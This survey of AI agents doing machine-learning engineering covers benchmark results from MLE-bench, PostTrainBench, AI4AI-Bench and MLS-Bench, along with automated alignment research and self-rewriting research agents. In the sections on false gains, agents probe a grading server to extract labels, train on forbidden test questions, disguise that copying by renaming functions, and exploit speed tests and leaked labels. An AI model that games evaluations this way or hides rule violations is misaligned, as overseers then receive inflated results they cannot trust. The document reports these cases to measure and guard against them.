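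Because the competitions are public, a model may have read the winning solutions during training. To check for this, Chan and colleagues measured how predictable the text of each competition page and its most popular discussion posts was to GPT-4o's base model, since models give higher probabilities to text they have seen before. Results were no better on competitions with more familiar text. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide where the problems came from, and the medal rate changed only from 8.5 to 8.4 per cent. A plagiarism detector compared the submitted programs with public ones and found no copying.

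These checks are reassuring about GPT-4o, but much less so about later models, which have seen more data and remember more of it. It is also hard to detect when a model has borrowed a winner's general strategy. Engineers also use what they have read about similar problems, which is not considered cheating, but such knowledge would not help with a problem that nobody has solved.

In October 2024 the best performer on MLE-bench, o1-preview with the AIDE scaffold, won medals in 16.9 per cent of attempts. With eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1 per cent of them. If every competition had been equally hard and the attempts independent, eight tries would have raised the rate to about 77 per cent. The much smaller gain means that the agent tended to succeed at the same competitions each time and kept failing at the others.

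More resources did not help much either. GPT-4o with AIDE went from 8.7 per cent after 24 hours to 11.8 per cent after 100. A second GPU made no clear difference, and Chan and colleagues saw no sign in the logs they read that the agent had tried to use it. Some runs also ended because agents started programs that overloaded the machine's memory.

### Searching over programs

AIDE treats engineering as a search for the program *s* that maximises a score *h*(*s*), such as accuracy on examples the program has not trained on. It keeps every program it has tried in a tree, where each branch leads from a program to a modified version of it. A fixed rule determines what to try next, and the language model writes the code.

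Suppose the task is to predict how many bicycles people will hire in a city each hour, one of the problems Jiang and colleagues used in their own tests. AIDE first prompts the model for several independent drafts, each with a short plan and a Python program. One draft might combine many decision trees, another might train a neural network, and a third might crash because it misreads the dates. AIDE runs them all, then returns the third to the model with the error message and allows a limited number of repairs. Next, it takes the best working program and prompts the model for exactly one change, such as treating weekends separately, so that the score shows the effect of that change. The result becomes a new branch, and AIDE again picks the best program in the tree.

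AIDE gives the model a summary of earlier programs and their scores instead of the full history, which keeps the prompt short even after hundreds of attempts. On Lite, AIDE raised o1-preview's medal rate from 7.6 to 36.4 per cent. Part of the gain comes from running for longer. Chan and colleagues found that two general-purpose scaffolds often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full day. AIDE keeps prompting the model for improvements until the 24 hours are over or the tree holds 500 programs.

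AIDE chooses the next program greedily, nearly always continuing from the current best. It can therefore miss a better approach that starts out worse, such as a neural network that would overtake the decision trees only after ten improvements. Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tested whether better search would help. They separated the search policy, which picks the program to work on, from the operators, which are the instructions for drafting, debugging and improving it. They then compared greedy search with Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between the best branches and those it has hardly explored, and evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs and combines the good ones.

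*ScienceFlow* (2026) notes that the cleverer search policies helped only marginally with AIDE's operators. The operators were the bottleneck, because a search policy can only choose among the programs the model writes and is of little use if they are all much alike. When Toledo and colleagues also improved the operators, their best combination raised the medal rate on Lite from 39.6 to 47.7 per cent. That is a real improvement, although it amounts to fewer than two additional medals on 22 competitions.

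*FML-bench* (2026) reaches a compatible result on 18 other machine-learning research tasks. Of the six agents it compares, a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent, and both did much better than the rest. Greedy search tended to work well where a program could be improved in many ways, and broader search where it could be improved in few. Neither the diversity of an agent's solutions nor the amount of compute it used was significantly related to its final performance.

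Toledo and colleagues also found that the scores an agent relies on during its search can mislead it. In the bicycle problem, the organisers supply the first 19 days of each month and test on the remaining days. If the agent checks its programs on hours picked at random from the first 19 days, the model will look better than it is, because it has trained on the hours just before and after each one. Comparing hundreds of programs makes the error worse, because the highest score is partly due to luck. A good engineer would notice the gap in the calendar and hold back whole days from the end of the period, which takes some research judgement even though the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score.

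A medal rate depends heavily on the scaffold as well as the model. *MARS* (2026) reports that on the 15 hardest competitions, AIDE won medals in 15.6 per cent of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8 per cent with the newer Gemini 3 Pro. With three attempts per competition, the difference is one medal. MLEvolve, a more recent scaffold, reached 42.2 per cent on the same competitions with Gemini 3 Pro, in half the time. The two scaffolds' results come from different laboratories, but differences in hardware are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

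*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also finds that the same model can perform very differently in different scaffolds. It concludes that scaffolding alone does not give a model robust skill, and proposes training the model itself on many small engineering tasks. Whether the skill sits in the model or in the program around it may not matter to a company that wants faster research, but it matters for the claim that gains compound. Better models produced only part of the rise in scores, and people wrote most of these scaffolds.

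### From 17 per cent to more than 70

OpenAI keeps a public leaderboard for MLE-bench. The table shows how the best results changed up to spring 2026, with medal rates in per cent.

| Date of entry | Agent | Main model | Low | Medium | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo (Toledo and colleagues) | o3 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
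| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 43.6 |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 75.8 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 56.4 |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 |
| February 2026 | Disarray (marked for leaked labels) | Four models together | 90.9 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 77.8 |

The leaderboard has a footnote for the last row because the data in some competitions include the answers. In one, agents predict whether a request for a free pizza on an internet forum will succeed, and the data include the name of the person who gave the pizza, if there was one. A program that looks only at that field can score perfectly. OpenAI lists four competitions with leaks of this kind and marks agents whose developers say they used leaked test labels. Disarray, with 77.78 per cent, has this mark. The best entries without it are MLEvolve and another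 agent, PiEvolve, both at 61.33 per cent.

The four known leaks cannot explain Disarray's whole lead. Its score corresponds to about 58 medals in 75 competitions. Even if it won medals in all four leaky competitions, excluding them would leave about 54 medals in the other 71, or roughly 77 per cent. But an agent that exploited known leaks may have exploited others that nobody has listed, and its developers have not published the code. The figure should not count as a measure of engineering skill until somebody has checked it. The lack of a mark on other entries does not prove they are honest either, because the mark depends on what developers disclose.

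OpenAI lists further faults, including wrongly prepared test sets and three competitions where the best and middling entries score almost the same, so medals depend on tiny differences. In total, it has identified problems with 11 of the 75 competitions, including 5 of the 22 in Lite. It has put off the repairs until a second version to avoid invalidating existing results.

Newer results suggest that agents can get past 70 per cent without help from leaks. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives self-reported medal rates of 70.7 per cent in the standard 24 hours, which it says equals the best published result, and 76.0 per cent in 48 hours, which it calls the highest ever reported on the full benchmark. The latter claim is true only if Disarray's result does not count. The system keeps the correct answers on a separate grading server that the agent cannot reach, but it also searches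 the web for methods, which makes it harder to rule out help from solutions that people have published.

AIDE mainly records programs and their results, while Pro² Agent also lists what may be limiting performance, with possible remedies and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each remedy. It tests one remedy at a time and adjusts its confidence according to the result. To decide what to test next, it calculates a priority for each remedy by dividing its confidence by one plus the number of earlier attempts at the same problem. A remedy with a confidence of 0.8 for a problem the agent has already tried to fix three times gets a priority of 0.2, so the agent first tests a remedy with a confidence of 0.5 for a problem it hasn't tried to fix yet.

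Chen and colleagues say that on difficult competitions this agent reached medal level within five rounds of experiments, while an earlier scaffold typically tried more than 70 versions without consistently reaching that level. If other laboratories confirm this, a scaffold can supply some of the discipline of a good researcher, such as working out why a program does badly before changing it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study might have benefited from a similar routine. But the confidence scores in Pro² Agent depend on experiments with a known measure of success, and in open-ended research somebody has to choose that measure first.

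### What a medal does not test

Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a model able to solve a large part of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. Two years later, agents can solve a large part of it, but the prediction was only partly right, because Kirgis and colleagues' agents could run the experiments but could not draw sound conclusions from them.

One reason is that both benchmarks define in advance what counts as better. MLE-bench provides a clear problem, fairly clean data and a formula for the score. The MLE-bench paper acknowledges that real AI R&D often begins without a clear problem statement, and that finding the right data and measure is part of the work. For the data filter described earlier, either benchmark would test how quickly an agent could build the filter once somebody had defined a numerical measure of good data, but not whether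 the agent could tell what good data is.

Besides making grading easy, an automatic score guides the search and lets a program discard failed attempts, so an agent can make poor attempts most of the time and still do well. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) notes that MLE-bench grades only the final result, which leaves agents free to reach it by methods that people would not use. That is fair if only the result matters, but an AI company also has to maintain the code, and neither benchmark checks whether a colleague could understand it. Jiang and colleagues found that AIDE's programs became more complex as the number of steps grew.

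The tasks are also small. AIDE writes each solution as a single file, whereas many engineers build a frontier company's training system over years, and a change to one part can break a distant part. Newer scaffolds can split a solution into several files, but the agent still writes all of them itself within a day or two. No expert worked on a RE-Bench task for longer than eight hours at a stretch. High scores on either benchmark therefore provide little evidence about projects that take weeks, in which early design decisions restrict later work.

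The consequences of a mistake differ even more. Most competitions in MLE-bench do not involve language models, and an agent can train hundreds of small models on one GPU in a day. If one of its programs has a silent bug, the program gets a lower score, the search moves on to another branch, and nobody finds the bug or needs to. A company that trains a frontier model cannot start 500 runs and keep the best, so it has to find the bug or, preferably, avoid it. The benchmarks barely measure either skill. Small trial runs reduce the problem because an agent can search freely among them, but only for changes that work the same way at full size.

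## Whether agents can improve the training of language models

An agent can win medals on MLE-bench without improving any system like itself. In 2026, researchers ran several tests that come closer to self-improvement. In some, an agent speeds up the code that trains a model, or picks the data and methods for training one. In others, it has to find a better training algorithm or rewrite the program that runs another research agent. Agents now seem far better than people at speeding up fixed training code, but their results are much weaker when the gain has to come from changing how a model learns.

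### Making training code faster

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it runs the same test. Claude must speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

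Claude's lead over people on this task is very large. Speedups multiply, so a person would have to find a fourfold gain almost three times in a row to reach a 52-fold speedup, each time in code whose easiest inefficiencies were already gone.

The figure of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so Anthropic warns in a footnote that it is not a real-world training speedup. Anthropic considers the comparisons between models and with a person more informative. Production code at an AI company leaves much less room for improvement. If a training system already achieves 40 per cent of the arithmetic its chips could perform in theory, a rewrite that does the same calculations can make it at most 2.5 times as fast.

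Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave agents more freedom in a project called autoresearch. The agent gets one file of training code and may change anything in it, including the model's architecture and the optimiser, which is the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments. Each trial trains a small model for five minutes, and the agent keeps an edit if the model's score improves. According to *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent's edits amount to a search over hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each training step, even though the setup would allow it to discover a new training method. The paper also reports that the agent does worse than CMA-ES and TPE, two older search programs that use no knowledge of machine learning and choose new numbers based on which earlier ones did well.

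### Choosing the data and the recipe

Engineers who post-train a model have to choose the data and training method as well as write the code. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests whether agents can do all of this. Each agent gets a base model, which has only been pre-trained, and a benchmark on which to raise the model's score. The agent has ten hours, one H100 GPU and internet access, but no starter code or data. It may not train on the test questions, change the evaluation or submit a different model. The paper pairs each of four base models, which have up to about 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, for a total of 28 combinations.

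In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make one of Google's Gemma models better at writing short Python programs. It found a suitable data set, wrote a filter to remove test questions and began training on about 203,000 examples. After almost six hours, training hit a time limit with 38 per cent of the work done. A few minutes of timing would have shown that it could not finish. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing configuration file that had stopped the evaluation from running, and trained once more on 30,000. The model's score rose from 0 to 37 per cent, and the use of Claude cost $4.62.

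The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent across all combinations. The base models averaged 7.5 per cent, and the developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1 per cent. Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no further training, the base models averaged 18.1 per cent, and only five of the 22 agent set-ups scored higher.

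*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. The table compares the versions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trained, one for each benchmark, with the developer's official version. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Skill | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Calling functions in the correct form | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 75.0 | 82.2 |
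| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Health advice | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| ArenaHard | Creative writing | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | | 36.5 | 44.8 |

The untrained model averages 4.5 per cent, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79 per cent of the gap to the official version. In March, the best agent closed 36 per cent. Results for one base model may not hold for all four, but the improvement is probably too large to be due to chance. Agents also have quite different strengths. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 37.2 per cent in creative writing on the same base model, but only 47.0 per cent in function calling.

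Beating an official model at function calling is a limited achievement, because Google's engineers had to produce one Gemma model that can chat, reason, write code and refuse dangerous requests in many languages, while an agent could neglect everything except its one benchmark. However, the agents had far less compute, since official post-training can take thousands of GPU-hours. Rank and colleagues conclude that agents can beat expert teams on narrow targets but cannot yet replace the whole process of making a versatile assistant.

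All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, a standard method in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning. Many agents wrote several versions of their training script, in one case ten, but they mostly changed the data and settings. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes newer scaffolds that organise this work better, for example by arranging different approaches to the data in a tree. RSI-Dojo itself generates many post-training tasks that can be used to train a model to do post-training. A model trained on these tasks would be the kind of specialised model the third premise requires.

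In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) had agents choose which examples a model trained on, while the model, the training program and the amount of training stayed fixed. This is much like the data filter described earlier, except that the agents had a score to improve. In mathematics, the model trained on the agents' selection solved 46.7 per cent of the 30 problems in a held-out competition at least once in 32 attempts, against 33.3 per cent after training on a random selection, a difference of four problems. Averaged over four held-out benchmarks, the gain was 5.9 percentage points by this generous measure but only 1.7 points in the average success rate of single attempts. Random selection is also a weak baseline. The agents evidently learned something useful about data, but the experiment does not compare them with an engineer who selects data professionally.

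### Changing how a model learns

Chi and colleagues argue that lasting self-improvement has to come mainly from better training algorithms, which get more ability out of the same compute. Later training runs can reuse both better algorithms and faster kernels, but kernel speed has a known limit, reached when the kernel uses all the arithmetic a chip provides. The supply of human text is also finite.

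AI4AI-Bench contains ten research repositories, each with code for a different kind of training or model editing, such as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or pruning, which removes parameters from a finished model. An agent has four hours on one B300 GPU to improve the algorithm, and it can test its ideas with a quick approximate measure. It then submits only its code. Chi and colleagues run this code from scratch for up to twelve hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator the agent never had access to. They run the original code in the same way for comparison.

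A score of 0.1 means the agent's code did as well as the original, and 1 means a perfect result. Above 0.1, the score is 0.1 + 0.9*f*, where *f* is the fraction of the gap between the original and a perfect result that the agent closed. In the pruning task, the original code leaves a language model with a perplexity of 53.4. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so perfect prediction would give 1. A submission that reduces perplexity to 16.2 lowers the loss from ln 53.4 = 3.98 to ln 16.2 = 2.79. That is 30 per cent of the way to zero, so the score is 0.37.

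Across 29 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort, the average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191. These scores understate the agents' performance, because no training algorithm could reach most of the perfect scores. For example, no language model can have a perplexity of 1, because text is not fully predictable. Chi and colleagues have no human results for comparison.

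The comparison with the original code is easier to interpret. The agent failed to match it in 124 of 290 attempts. Agents did especially badly on two tasks that resemble ordinary post-training of language models. In supervised fine-tuning for programming, the best of the 29 results was 13.8 per cent, against 12.7 for the original code. In distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one, the best result was 44.9 per cent, against 43.6 for the original code.

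Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the agents' changes by whether they affected how the training run proceeds (its length, its settings, which saved version to keep) or how the model being trained learns (what it optimises, what feedback it gets, how it updates its parameters, which data it uses). Of 263 submissions, 141 affected only how the run proceeds, even though the instructions asked for a better training algorithm. These averaged 0.126, while the other 122 averaged 0.226. The gap is partly due to stronger models attempting changes to learning more often, so weaker models might gain less by trying them. Agents made such changes in 8 per cent of submissions at the lowest reasoning effort and 64 per cent at the highest, and the average score roughly doubled.

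One task raises the averages considerably. Its original code uses reinforcement learning to train a language model on board puzzles, and the model solves 17 per cent of them. Several agents instead generated many boards, computed the best moves with a program and trained the model to imitate those moves, after which it solved every puzzle. This was sensible, but it works only where a program can already compute the right answer. Without this task, submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.182, against 0.128 for the rest.

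Even good engineering often improved results only slightly. In another task, the agent has to combine 72 versions of an image model into one better model. One agent loaded all 72 into the GPU's memory and rearranged the calculation, which cut the time to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38 seconds. It could then compare far more combinations, yet no submission on this task raised accuracy by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

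*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether agents can invent methods. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent must design a better version of one component, such as an optimiser or a loss function, and cannot change the rest of the program. The agent sees the code of at least three human methods, including the best one the researchers could reproduce. Its own method must then work in at least three settings, such as different data sets or model sizes. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a method that scores 0.8 in one setting and 0.2 in another gets 0.4 instead of the ordinary average of 0.5.

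The best human methods scored an average of 42.6 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. The agents had seen the human methods, but on average they replaced the best one with something worse. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human methods on the 18 tasks about language models, with 43.8 against 43.7, and Claude Opus 4.6 clearly beat them in optimisation. The agents had only 20 actions and three test runs per task, while human researchers may have worked on a method for months. Developers have also released stronger models since.

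According to the experts who read the submissions, agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had seen and presented the result as new. Novel components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why those components should help. The weaker models did better when Lyu and colleagues asked them to tune rather than invent, but this made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The common claim that agents can tune but not invent therefore fits weaker models better than strong ones.

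Lyu and colleagues also found that most agents did worse when they could choose how to use their compute, which may be a more important weakness. In five tasks on pre-training language models, they replaced two full-size test runs with a compute budget that agents could use as they liked. With the same number of tokens, training the smallest model takes about a seventh as much compute as training the full-size one, so an agent could run a dozen small experiments instead of two large ones. Four of the five agents did worse, and the only one that improved, GPT-5.4, used little of its budget. Using such a budget well takes research judgement, which companies need for every expensive training run.

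### An open problem with a fixed score

Agents did much better on an open research problem at Anthropic, where they had a reliable score and could make many inexpensive attempts. The problem, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is weaker. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In the small-scale version studied, a model with half a billion parameters labels which of two chat answers is better, and a model with 4 billion learns from those labels, some of which are wrong.

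The measure is the share of the performance gap a method recovers. If the weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 64.6 per cent has recovered 23 per cent of the gap. In the actual project, two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and recovered 23 per cent. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 97 per cent. They shared findings on a forum and worked a total of 800 hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a shorter account of the project, puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

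People chose the problem and the score, but the agents proposed the methods and designed the experiments. One of their methods gave more weight to labels that agreed with the strong model's internal signs of which answer was right. The comparison with the two researchers was uneven, because the researchers adjusted existing methods while the agents could invent new ones, and because at eight hours a day the researchers would have had only about 112 hours combined.

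The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Anthropic calls setting these directions the only meaningful role that people played. Without the directions, most of the agents soon settled on the same few ideas, made slower progress and ended with a lower score.

The methods were also less effective in other settings. The best one worked on mathematics and programming data too, but another failed on programming. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods, though not the highest-scoring one, with Anthropic's production system and Claude Sonnet 4. It improved performance by half a percentage point, which could have been due to chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results vanished in production, but this was the only method tried there. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the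 strong model's own judgements badly and that a better technique might have worked.

Wen and colleagues use the project to question whether AI needs research taste. They suggest that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, trying a wide variety of directions might work just as well. That is plausible for their problem, where training a model took less than two hours, but much less plausible for a frontier model's final training run.

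### Gains that exist only in the score

Agents often found ways to raise their scores on these tests without improving the model in the intended way. In the weak-to-strong project, they could submit predictions to a grading server as often as they liked. Some agents discovered the correct labels by changing the prediction for one example, submitting again and checking whether the score went up. Others trained models from many random starting values, kept the one that happened to score highest and used it to train the next one. On the mathematics data, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak teacher. Limiting the number of submissions did not stop this unless the limit was very strict.

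None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The researchers used the chat data for the main result because they were the hardest to exploit, but because submissions were unlimited, the 97 per cent may still be somewhat too high. The best method also succeeded on two other kinds of data, which is better evidence that it really worked.

Agents in PostTrainBench trained models on test questions even though the rules forbade it. Some loaded the test set directly. Others copied its questions into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples, and Claude Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in copied programming problems, which made the copying harder to spot. One agent gave up on training and submitted the developer's official model instead. Another noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, struggled for several more hours, and then did so anyway,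 probably because the rule was no longer in its working memory. Rank and colleagues had a language model look for violations and gave offending runs the base model's score, but this judge can miss violations and flag innocent runs.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in that test, also had the most flagged runs, 12 out of 84. Rank and colleagues infer that more capable agents are better at finding loopholes. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flagged runs, so training and instructions may matter as much as ability.

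False gains can also arise without cheating. When Lyu and colleagues let agents search for much longer with only two of the three settings visible, scores in those two held steady or rose while the score in the hidden one fell. Ding and colleagues found that later improvements in the score their agents could see did not always carry over to held-out problems. A company that automates its research would need evaluations that its agents cannot see or influence. It would also have to keep replacing them, because an evaluation becomes less independent each time its results guide the next experiment.

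### Agents that rewrite research agents

An agent can also improve the program that runs an agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI, the company that developed AIDE. In its inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for a set of AI research tasks. In its outer loop, another agent reads the inner agent's program and results and rewrites the program. If the new version does better on data that the inner agent cannot see, it becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. Each version gets the same budget in dollars, so it can't do better simply by using more compute.

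The inner agent started as a simplified version of AIDE. The outer agent was the company's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The production agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two more complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

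The original agent searched greedily, as AIDE does. The final version rotates among five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and regularly continues work on its best program under a different strategy to avoid getting stuck. It also sends the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. This made prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, so the same money paid for more attempts. These techniques are well known, but the system chose and combined them without help. It also kept some useless parts, such as a new rule for avoiding lucky scores that never changed the agent's choice of program in any later test.

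Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection: MLE-bench, FML-bench, a set of difficult programming contests and a weather-forecasting problem. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four. On MLE-bench and the weather problem, an earlier version beat the final one, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere. Still, these results are good evidence that some of the loop's improvements carry over to tasks outside the selection.

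False gains also became less common. The researchers asked the agents to write faster GPU kernels, then tested whether those kernels still saved time in real training programs. The original agent exploited the speed test in 55 per cent of cases, the final one in 32 per cent and the production agent in 39 per cent. The rate fell even though the loop had never selected against such exploits, possibly because each new version had to do well on hidden data, which makes tricks that only work on visible scores less useful.

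For gains to compound, the improved agent also has to be better at making improvements. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by comparing an agent from the middle of the run with the production agent in the role of outer agent. Each rewrote the same starting program in three runs of 50 steps. The average grade reached 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the production agent. The improved agent neared its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

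All these runs ended near the original run's 0.778, so the tasks or the inner agent's language model may have limited the results and hidden any difference between the two outer agents. AIDE² changes only the scaffold, not the language models inside it. An AI company could also train a better model, but each round would take far longer and cost far more. Even with fixed models, Srikanth and colleagues considered the additional runs needed for a firm answer too expensive.

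## Whether machine-learning engineering is a narrow skill

The third premise is that a specialised language model could become good enough at machine-learning engineering to improve AI while remaining ordinary, or poor, at everything else. This is a claim about the models themselves, which AIDE² left unchanged. Whether such a model is possible depends partly on what "narrow" means, since people use the word for three properties that do not always occur together.

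### Three senses of "narrow"

A system has narrow training if it learned from only one kind of data or task, narrow competence if it does only one kind of task well, and narrow effects if its work has little influence outside one field.

| System | Training | Competence | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Chess only | Chess only | Chess only |
| Compiler that optimises itself | None, since people write its rules | Translating programs | Every program it translates |
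| Hyperparameter tuner | None beyond the results of its own trials | Choosing numbers | Almost any model, usually by a small amount |
| Coding model | General text, then extra programming | Strongest in code, but fairly broad | Wherever people use software |
| Full research agent | Broad | Broad | Broad |

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a chip can run, and many compilers can translate their own source code. When programmers add a rule that makes translated programs faster, the compiler can apply the rule to itself and run faster too. Its skill is as narrow as a chess engine's, but it affects every program compiled with it. Its self-improvement ends almost immediately. If the faster compiler translates its own source code again, it produces the same program, because running faster has not given it any new rules.

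A hyperparameter tuner can help train nearly any model, but it changes only the numbers someone tells it to change. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, recalls that such tools caused excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job.

A model's abilities can also be broader or narrower than its training suggests. Developers usually make a coding model by giving a general model extra training on programs, so the coding model can still discuss history. A developer can train a model on many subjects and then remove some of its abilities.

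The third premise is about how narrow a model's competence is, and it doesn't require the model to be as narrow as a chess engine. The model may know some biology and write passable speeches, as long as it can surpass people at engineering without surpassing them at biology or speechwriting. Its effects would not be narrow if the rest of the argument is right, because a model that speeds up AI research affects everything that the resulting AI systems affect, however little it knows about any of it.

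### Frontis-MA1, a model trained for engineering

The clearest example of a specialised model so far comes from *Frontis-MA1* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A team from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University took Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model with 35 billion parameters, and trained it further on machine-learning engineering. They also built OpenMLE, a set of programs for creating the training tasks, training the model and running it as an agent.

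OpenMLE has 5,758 tasks that work like MLE-bench competitions. Of these, 156 come from papers and existing benchmarks, 2,240 are converted Kaggle competitions, and 3,362 were made from Kaggle data sets by an automated pipeline. A language model checked the tasks for faults such as leaked answers or targets that a trivial rule could predict. OpenMLE excludes competitions that appear in MLE-bench. About 87 per cent of the tasks involve sorting things into categories or predicting a number.

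Yang and colleagues trained the model on four operations that a search program can combine. Draft, Improve and Debug correspond to AIDE's steps of writing a solution, changing one thing in it and repairing a failed program. Crossover merges two solutions. In the bicycle problem described earlier, it might take one program's treatment of weekends and another's neural network.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on 26,259 examples, of which 17,245 were complete solutions and 9,014 were steps in revising a solution. GLM-4.7, a larger general model, wrote all but 651 of the examples. The team ran the programs and kept the good ones. A revision had to improve on the program it started from, and the final program had to reach medal level.

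In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote 16 programs for each prompt and the training system ran them. Because the tasks use different measures, the system converted each score to a reward between 0 and 1, with a range based on the best programs found so far for that task. It then compared the programs in the group. A program with reward *r* gets a training signal of roughly

e^(β*r*) ÷ (average of e^(β*r*) over the other programs) − 1,

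where β determines how much the best programs count. A negative signal makes the model less likely to write such a program. Suppose four programs earn rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and β is 3. Their signals are about −0.92, −0.58, 0.29 and 2.65, so the best program gets about nine times as strong a push as the runner-up, though its reward is only a quarter higher. This suits a search that keeps only its best result.

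Here too, some models gamed the score. In early experiments, smaller models learned to submit the sample answers in random order. The team had another language model check each program for such tricks before it ran, and penalized any it found.

Yang and colleagues tested the result on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, allowing twelve hours per competition on one consumer GPU. Their "Medal Average" is the medal rate averaged over runs. The table also gives the average share of human competitors each system beat. All figures are percentages.

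| Model | Search program or scaffold | Medal Average | Human competitors beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (base) | OpenMLE's standard search | 39.39 | 58.3 |
| Frontis-MA1 | OpenMLE's standard search | 60.61 | 76.5 |
| Frontis-MA1 | OpenMLE's enhanced search | 71.21 | 81.3 |
| GLM-4.7 (source of the examples) | OpenMLE's standard search | 51.52 | 65.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | OpenMLE's enhanced search | 66.67 | 81.6 |
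| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 63.64 | 82.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 72.73 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 72.73 | 88.9 |

With the same search program, training raised the medal rate by 21 percentage points, or nearly five competitions. The standard deviation between the three runs was 6 points for the base model and 8 for the trained one, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. The team also repeated the training on an older model with 30 billion parameters, and its medal rate rose from 34.85 to 53.03 per cent. Frontis-MA1 outperformed GLM-4.7, which had written most of its training examples, by two competitions. The gap is small, but it suggests that Frontis-MA1 did more than copy GLM-4.7.

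The enhanced search adds advice drawn from public competition material, excluding anything related to MLE-bench, and runs programs on several GPUs in parallel within the same total budget. It brought Frontis-MA1 to within two percentage points of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 times as many as Frontis-MA1. However, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had only one run each, in scaffolds designed for general programming. They might also do better with the enhanced search, since it raised GLM-5.2's score to 66.67 per cent, from 59.09 per cent in Claude Code. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol also beat a larger share of human competitors than Frontis-MA1 did.

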